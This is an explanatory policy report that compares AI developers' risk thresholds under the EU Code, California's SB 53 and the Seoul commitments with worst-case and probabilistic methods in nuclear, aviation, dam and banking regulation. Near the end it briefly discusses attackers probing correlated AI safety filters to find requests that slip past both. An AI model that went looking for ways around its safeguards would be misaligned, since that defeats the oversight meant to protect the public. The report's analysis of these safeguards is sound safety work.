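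The UK's national risk register has no separate entry for AI, but at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK and South Korea announced voluntary commitments by 16 AI companies, including China's Zhipu AI. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They may define these thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. A risk estimate is therefore optional under these commitments, whereas the EU Code requires one alongside the thresholds.

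### Checking one biological threshold

Suppose the imaginary developer's safety framework has an entry that pairs a capability with a response: "If the model at least doubles a novice's chance of producing a known virus in the laboratory, we will block dangerous requests and tighten security for the weights." Suppose also that the developer has signed the EU Code and is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and that its new model is above both compute limits.

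| Addition to the entry | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario leading from the virus to mass harm | Required | Not required |
| Measurable test | Required | Developer describes how it assesses the threshold |
| Higher tier that the model hasn't reached | Required | Optional |
| Safety margin | Required | Not required |
| Estimate of probability and severity | Required, in words or numbers | Not required |
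| Forecast of when a model will pass the next tier | Required | Not required |
| Disclosure of the framework | Unredacted copy for the AI Office | Public, with limited redactions |

The developer can make the test measurable by taking a baseline from the trial with 153 novices, in which 6.6% of the control group finished the central tasks. A doubling would be 13.2%. The control group had the internet but no AI tools, so the comparison also fits California's exclusion for information available elsewhere.

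For the safety margin, the developer could treat the tier as reached unless a trial rules out a 1.5-fold rise. This rule is strict enough that even the models of mid-2025, which gave novices no significant help, would have counted as reaching the tier, because the trial's 95% interval ran up to 2.62. The developer would then need a higher tier, such as a tenfold rise, and a forecast of when a model might reach it.

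The EU report has to compare the risk with and without safeguards. In an invented example, the new model triples each attempt's chance of success from a baseline of 1 in 100,000, the safeguards remove 90% of the added risk, and the developer accepts an added annual risk of at most 1 in 10,000.

| Attempts a year | Added annual risk, no safeguards | Added annual risk, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
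| 1 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 5,000 |

The developer could summarise the right-hand column as "unlikely" and pair it with "critical" severity, which is an acceptable format under Measure 3.4. Justifying the decision under Measure 4.1 is harder, because with 100 attempts a year the risk is twice the limit even after the safeguards. The developer would have to give reasons to expect far fewer attempts, or improve the safeguards until they remove 95% of the added risk. It should also list a rise in attempts among the conditions that would invalidate its justification.

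California requires the developer to publish the framework and to explain how it reviews the results before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside assessors. The developer should check that the framework's entries cover attacks that would injure or kill just over 50 people, including chemical attacks, because a threshold for viruses doesn't cover nerve agents.

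The developer can leave the table of probabilities out of the public version, but the table is now in its files and in its report to the AI Office. If the developer told Californians that the risk was negligible while its own figures ranged up to twice its limit, it could have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

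## What nuclear, dam and financial regulators accept

AI regulators have had little time to learn whether thresholds and scenarios work. Nuclear, dam and bank regulators have used similar methods for much longer, because they also have to prevent disasters with too few past cases to show how often they happen. In each field, some of the main rules state which events a reactor, dam or bank must withstand, whether or not anyone can estimate how often those events will happen. Regulators have since added probabilities to many of these rules, though bank regulators have also removed some.

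### Accidents that a reactor has to survive

Early reactor designers had seen too few accidents to estimate their frequency. Safety experts instead chose particular accidents, called design-basis accidents, and required every reactor to withstand them. A standard example is a sudden break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water. The designer must assume that this pipe has broken and one piece of safety equipment has also failed, then show that the remaining equipment keeps the fuel cool and the radiation contained. The design passes or fails on this test, which doesn't require an estimate of how often pipes break.

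The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes this as one of the "three D's" of early safety, along with deterministic (conservative) design and defence in depth (several independent barriers). It requires more of designers than a reasonable worst case requires of UK officials, who only have to plan a response.

Designing a reactor to withstand a chosen set of accidents doesn't cover worse ones. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study known as WASH-740, which assumed that a reactor released much of its radioactive material and estimated up to 3,400 deaths. The experts involved thought such an accident extremely unlikely but couldn't calculate how unlikely. The industry then spent many years trying to estimate that probability.

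### The Reactor Safety Study

The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, was the first full probabilistic assessment of reactor accidents. No large American power reactor had melted down, so the analysts calculated the probability of a meltdown from smaller events that had happened. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a safety system to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. Analysts can estimate how often many of those failures happen from records.

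Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, the fuel overheats once in a million years. But if whatever breaks the pipe, such as an earthquake, also cuts the power to the cooling system one time in ten, the fuel overheats about once in 100,000 years, although each component is as reliable as before. Engineers call such linked failures common-cause failures.

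The study's press release said nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than non-nuclear human activities. Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings about the study, especially its summary, and in 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it concluded that the study had "greatly understated" their error bounds. Data were often inadequate, some of the statistics were questionable, and the analysts had no good way to quantify common-cause failures. Lewis said in a broadcast interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the group was sure only that the study's stated uncertainty was too small.

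In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. It kept the method and still let staff use the estimates to compare designs or accident sequences, provided they considered the criticisms and didn't base decisions mainly on the estimates.

Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The study's reputation recovered because, according to the American Nuclear Society, it had identified key safety weaknesses that led to the accident. The study had therefore been more useful for finding weak points than for stating the total risk. SaferAI hopes its cyber models will be useful in the same way.

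It is harder to say whether the total was badly wrong. The power industry's research institute, EPRI, defended it. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the results were at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and were probably pessimistic. The study had put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so about one core melt would be expected at that rate, but five cores melted at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima alone.

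This check is crude, since the study covered only two American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. Three of the five melted cores were at Fukushima and failed after a single tsunami, so there were only three accidents. If the expected number were one, three or more would occur about 8% of the time. The record therefore doesn't clearly refute the estimate, but Fukushima was a common-cause failure of the kind that Lewis's group said the analysts couldn't quantify.

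### Three analyses in one safety case

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now expects operators of the most hazardous plants to combine three kinds of analysis. Its current principles date from 2014 and were revised in 2020.

In the first, design-basis analysis, "risk is not quantified". The operator makes pessimistic assumptions and checks the safety equipment against fixed rules, much as designers did in the 1950s. But the operator still uses frequency to decide which faults to analyse this way. It can leave out plant faults expected less often than about once in 100,000 years, natural hazards expected less often than once in 10,000 years on a cautious estimate, and usually any sequence of failures expected less often than once in 10 million years. For example, if a fault occurs once in 1,000 years and its protection fails once in 10,000 attempts, the sequence is expected once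 in 10 million years, exactly at the limit.

Frequency also affects how strictly ONR judges the result. The table shows the highest radiation dose that anyone outside the site should receive from a design-basis fault, in millisieverts (mSv). The legal limit for a member of the public in a normal year is 1 mSv.

| Expected frequency of the initial fault | Highest dose off site |
|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 1 mSv |
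| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | 10 mSv |
| Once in 10,000 to 100,000 years | 100 mSv |

An operator could try to get round the cut-off by dividing a fault into several narrower ones. A fault expected three times in 100,000 years is inside the design basis, but four equally likely versions of it, listed separately, would all be outside. ONR therefore says operators should not subdivide similar events to evade the requirements. The UK's national risk scenarios have the same weakness.

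The second analysis is probabilistic and estimates the plant's overall risk. Engineers should use the plant's own failure data where they can, then data from similar equipment, and expert judgement only where neither exists. They also look for any one type of accident that contributes a tenth or more of the total risk, because the design probably needs attention there. Inspectors shouldn't let an operator argue a figure down slightly to get under a target, because a small change in an estimate doesn't make an unsafe plant safe.

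Severe accident analysis, the third kind, allows for the possibility that the first two are wrong. Analysts start from a badly damaged plant and work out what the staff would need to regain control, so it is a form of conditional analysis. Operators shouldn't dismiss a severe accident on grounds of frequency alone. At older plants, this work has led to better emergency power supplies for long grid failures. Fukushima shows why it is worth doing. The plant's owner had assessed the site for a tsunami of about 6 metres, but the 2011 tsunami was more than twice as high and disabled most of the emergency power.

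The UK's draft revision of these principles, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps all three analyses and the cut-off of once in 100,000 years for plant faults. Under the draft, the total chance of accidents that kill 100 or more people should be below 1 in 100,000 a year, and inspectors needn't press for improvements once it is below 1 in 10 million a year. The draft also lets inspectors focus on the hazard itself where the hazard is high or too little is known about the risk.

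The consultation document (ONR, 2026) renames the numerical targets "risk indicators" to make clear that inspectors use them to decide where to look and that they aren't goals for operators. ONR plans to publish the final version in December 2026, and to update the risk framework once a government panel reports on how much nuclear risk is tolerable.

US practice has moved further towards probabilistic assessment but does not always require it. Such assessment complements the older licensing rules and is central to Part 53, a voluntary alternative that the commission approved in March 2026 (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). Part 53 lets a company use "other systematic risk evaluations" instead (eCFR, *Analysis requirements*), but the company must still analyse at least one design-basis accident (CustomsMobile's copy of the rule, *Licensing-basis events*).

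### One in a billion flight-hours

The best-known numerical safety limit is aviation's, which is one in a billion per flight-hour for each possible catastrophic failure. Regulators derived it from past crashes. Airliners of the time had roughly one serious accident per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this rate equally among them.

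Nobody can confirm such a low rate by watching aircraft fly. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion flight-hours without the failure, or 50 years of flying by all the world's jets if they flew 60 million hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose each of two flight-control computers fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours, which is well inside the limit. But if 1% of failures disable both computers, the rate is one in 10 million hours, 100 times the limit.

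So the limit depends on good records of how often components fail and good reasons to think they fail independently. Airlines and manufacturers have the records because identical parts fly on thousands of aircraft and mechanics report faults long before they cause a crash. Independence is harder to establish, so regulators also forbid any design in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

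Software is an exception, because it doesn't wear out and an error in it may appear only in conditions nobody tested. Aviation standards assign software a level according to how bad its failure would be, and don't require developers to estimate its failure rate. The highest levels require much more extensive reviews and tests. AI companies do something similar when they choose a model's safeguards according to its capabilities. The failure-rate calculation also excludes sabotage, which other rules cover.

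The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer misjudges the severity of a failure. Boeing's flight-control software could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The company had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem, so it didn't treat the failure as catastrophic, and the ban on catastrophic single failures didn't stop the design. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

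### The most rain that can fall

Dam engineers have relied on a worst case for longer than nuclear engineers have. For more than 75 years, American engineers have designed high-hazard structures to withstand the flood from the probable maximum precipitation, according to the National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024). Despite the word "probable", engineers treated this as the most rain that could physically fall on an area in a given time. If it were a true physical limit, they would not need to know its frequency, because a dam that could withstand it could withstand any possible rainfall.

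The traditional method starts from the largest storms on record. A meteorologist estimates the moisture in the air during a storm, compares it with the most the air could plausibly hold in that place and season, and scales up the rainfall in proportion. If a storm dropped 500 millimetres of rain from air holding 60 millimetres of water, and the maximum was 75 millimetres, the adjusted rainfall would be 625 millimetres. The meteorologist then moves the storm to the dam's catchment, repeats the process for other storms, and uses the largest results.

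The number therefore depends on which storms happened to be recorded, how far the meteorologist was willing to move them, and whether a wetter storm would also produce rain more efficiently. Real storms have exceeded some of the resulting "maximums". The estimates also included no statement of uncertainty and assumed an unchanging climate.

The National Academies found weaknesses in the scientific foundations of probable maximum precipitation and recommended redefining it as the depth of rain with an extremely low chance of being exceeded in a year, for a stated climate period. The new definition removes the claim that rainfall has a known upper bound. Because each estimate applies to a stated period, researchers can also revise it as the climate warms.

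The change makes explicit a risk that the word "maximum" obscured. The US has more than 16,000 high-hazard dams. If engineers had designed every one for rain with an annual chance of 1 in 10,000, rain would exceed the design level at one or two of them per year on average. With an annual chance of 1 in 1,000,000, that would happen at one dam about every 60 years. Most such storms wouldn't destroy a dam, because the design usually leaves some margin. But a regulator now has to say which of these rates is acceptable, because "extremely low" doesn't specify one.

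Since nobody has 10,000 years of rainfall records, researchers would have to estimate the probability with computer models of the atmosphere. If they simulated 100,000 years of weather, they would expect about ten years with rain above the 1-in-10,000 level. More simulation would reduce the random error in this count but not any error in the model. The estimate would still have a better basis than a guess, because the equations for moisture and wind also apply to storms nobody has seen.

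The National Academies call the old standard successful, and few high-hazard structures have failed because a flood was bigger than the design allowed for. So a standard without frequency estimates can protect people for decades even if its scientific justification is weak, as long as its users add enough caution. That caution costs money, and engineers couldn't tell from the old number how much safety the money bought.

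The old maximum remains in use, and replacing it will take years. In June 2024 the committee proposed short-term improvements first and model-based estimates later. GZA, an engineering consultancy, reports that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration will lead the next phase and could produce its first new estimates in June 2030 if the work is fully funded.

### Recessions, failures and outages

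Bank regulators use scenarios to test whether a bank would survive a particular disaster. In a supervisory stress test, the regulator describes a severe recession, and each large bank's losses and income are projected to see how much capital it would have left. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. The Bank of England's 2025 scenario included a 28% fall in house prices and a rise in unemployment to 8.5%.

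The first big American stress test, in 2009, covered 19 companies and found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. It helped to restore confidence because investors could see what the regulators had assumed. But unemployment averaged 9.3% that year, which was worse than the 8.9% in the test's adverse scenario.

A test can also check for the wrong weakness. Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, comfortably passed the EU's test in July 2011 but needed a government rescue that October. It had lost access to short-term funding, while the test measured capital. UK pandemic planners made a similar mistake when they prepared for influenza.

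Reverse stress tests address this problem by starting from failure. UK regulators introduced them after the financial crisis. A bank defines the point at which its business would no longer be viable, for instance because nobody will lend to it, then works back to the events that could cause this. A bank that depends on short-term loans would soon identify a freeze in the loan market, like the one that destroyed Northern Rock's business in 2007, even if none of the bank's economists were forecasting one.

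The bank can begin the exercise without a probability, but at the end it has to judge how likely the events are and take precautions if the risk of failure is unacceptably high. Without that judgment, it would have to protect itself against every imaginable way to fail.

A separate set of UK rules covers interruptions to services, such as a payment system that stops working. Firms have to assume that a disruption has happened, whatever its cause. They identify their important services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the longest or worst disruption that customers and the financial system could bear. They then test whether they could stay within these tolerances in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Since March 2025, the rules have required firms to be able to stay within them.

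Suppose a bank decides that customers can go without payments for one day at most, and a test shows it would need three days to recover from losing its main data centre. The bank has to close the gap, perhaps with a second data centre. It can't leave the gap open on the grounds that the loss is unlikely, unless it is willing to call the scenario implausible. This rule is similar to an if-then commitment.

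Past events strongly influence what counts as plausible. Regulators suggest that firms draw on earlier incidents and near misses, including those at other companies. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system and took until December to return to normal service. No bank can now call a failed migration implausible. A firm can more easily leave an unprecedented kind of outage out of its scenarios.

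These tests concern whether a firm could cope. The minimum capital rules for banks that use their own risk models still start from probabilities. The international formula takes the share of loans that default in an average year, *PD*, and estimates the share that would default in a year so bad that it comes once in 1,000 years:

bad-year share = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(*PD*) + √*ρ* × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − *ρ*)]

Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability, and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The correlation *ρ* measures how strongly borrowers tend to get into trouble at the same time. Regulators set it at 0.15 for home loans, so if 1% default in an average year, about 11% default in the bad year. If the bank loses a fifth of each defaulted loan, it loses £2.2 million that year on £100 million of loans. Regulators expect it to cover the average loss of £0.2 million from ordinary income, so capital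 must cover the remaining £2 million or so.

A bank may have as little as five years of its own default records, far too few to show what happens once in 1,000 years, so the formula relies on an assumed correlation, *ρ*. If *ρ* were 0.30, the share defaulting in the bad year would be 22% instead of 11%. The other input, the average default rate, is well grounded because it comes from many thousands of loans.

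Scenarios also affect capital. In the US, the fall in a bank's capital during the stress test helps set the extra buffer it must hold above the minimum. The division between readiness and capital is therefore not strict, and regulators evidently don't trust either method enough to use it alone.

Bank regulators have moved away from probabilities for fraud, outages and other operational losses. They used to let large banks model these losses themselves and hold enough capital to cover a 1-in-1,000-year loss. But huge losses are rare and differ greatly, and banks with similar businesses produced results that were hard to compare. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided to replace the models with a simpler formula based mainly on a bank's income.

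### How much of this applies to AI

In these fields, regulators have kept using fixed accidents and scenarios to decide what a system must withstand. They have added probabilities mainly to judge total risk, choose which events to include and compare one weakness with another. They have relied on probabilities most where they had plenty of data on the parts, as with valves, aircraft components and home loans, and least for software, sabotage and unusual operational losses. A handful of cases from a few countries can't establish more than that. In particular, they don't show that regulators always end up with probabilities, since dam engineers went without them for most of a century and bank regulators gave some up.

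AI has much less of this component data. Researchers can measure some parts, such as how often a filter misses a dangerous request. But a pump keeps the same design for decades, while a filter's miss rate may change with the next model or the next trick that users discover. AI safeguards also may not be independent. Two filters that each miss 1% of dangerous requests would both miss only 1 in 10,000 if their errors were unrelated. But filters trained on similar examples will probably miss many of the same requests, so the combined rate could be close to 1%.

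Attackers make this worse because, unlike earthquakes and pump failures, they can study the defences and look for the one request that gets past both filters. Nuclear regulators recognise this difference, and ONR covers security in separate principles. Nuclear security rules commonly use a design-basis threat, a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and skills. Intelligence about real groups informs the description, but the plant doesn't have to estimate how often they will attack. For stolen model weights and biological misuse, the design-basis threat is a closer precedent than the design-basis accident. AI companies already do something similar when they say which kinds of thieves their security should stop.

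The pace of change may be the hardest difference to handle. A reactor runs for decades, and its operator typically carries out a full safety review every ten years. Dam engineers may wait until 2030 for new rainfall estimates, which is tolerable because the climate changes fairly slowly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 seven weeks apart. A probabilistic assessment that took a year to prepare would describe a model the company had already replaced. A fixed test of what the safeguards must withstand is quicker to repeat, but attackers' abilities also grow as models improve, so the test would need frequent revision.
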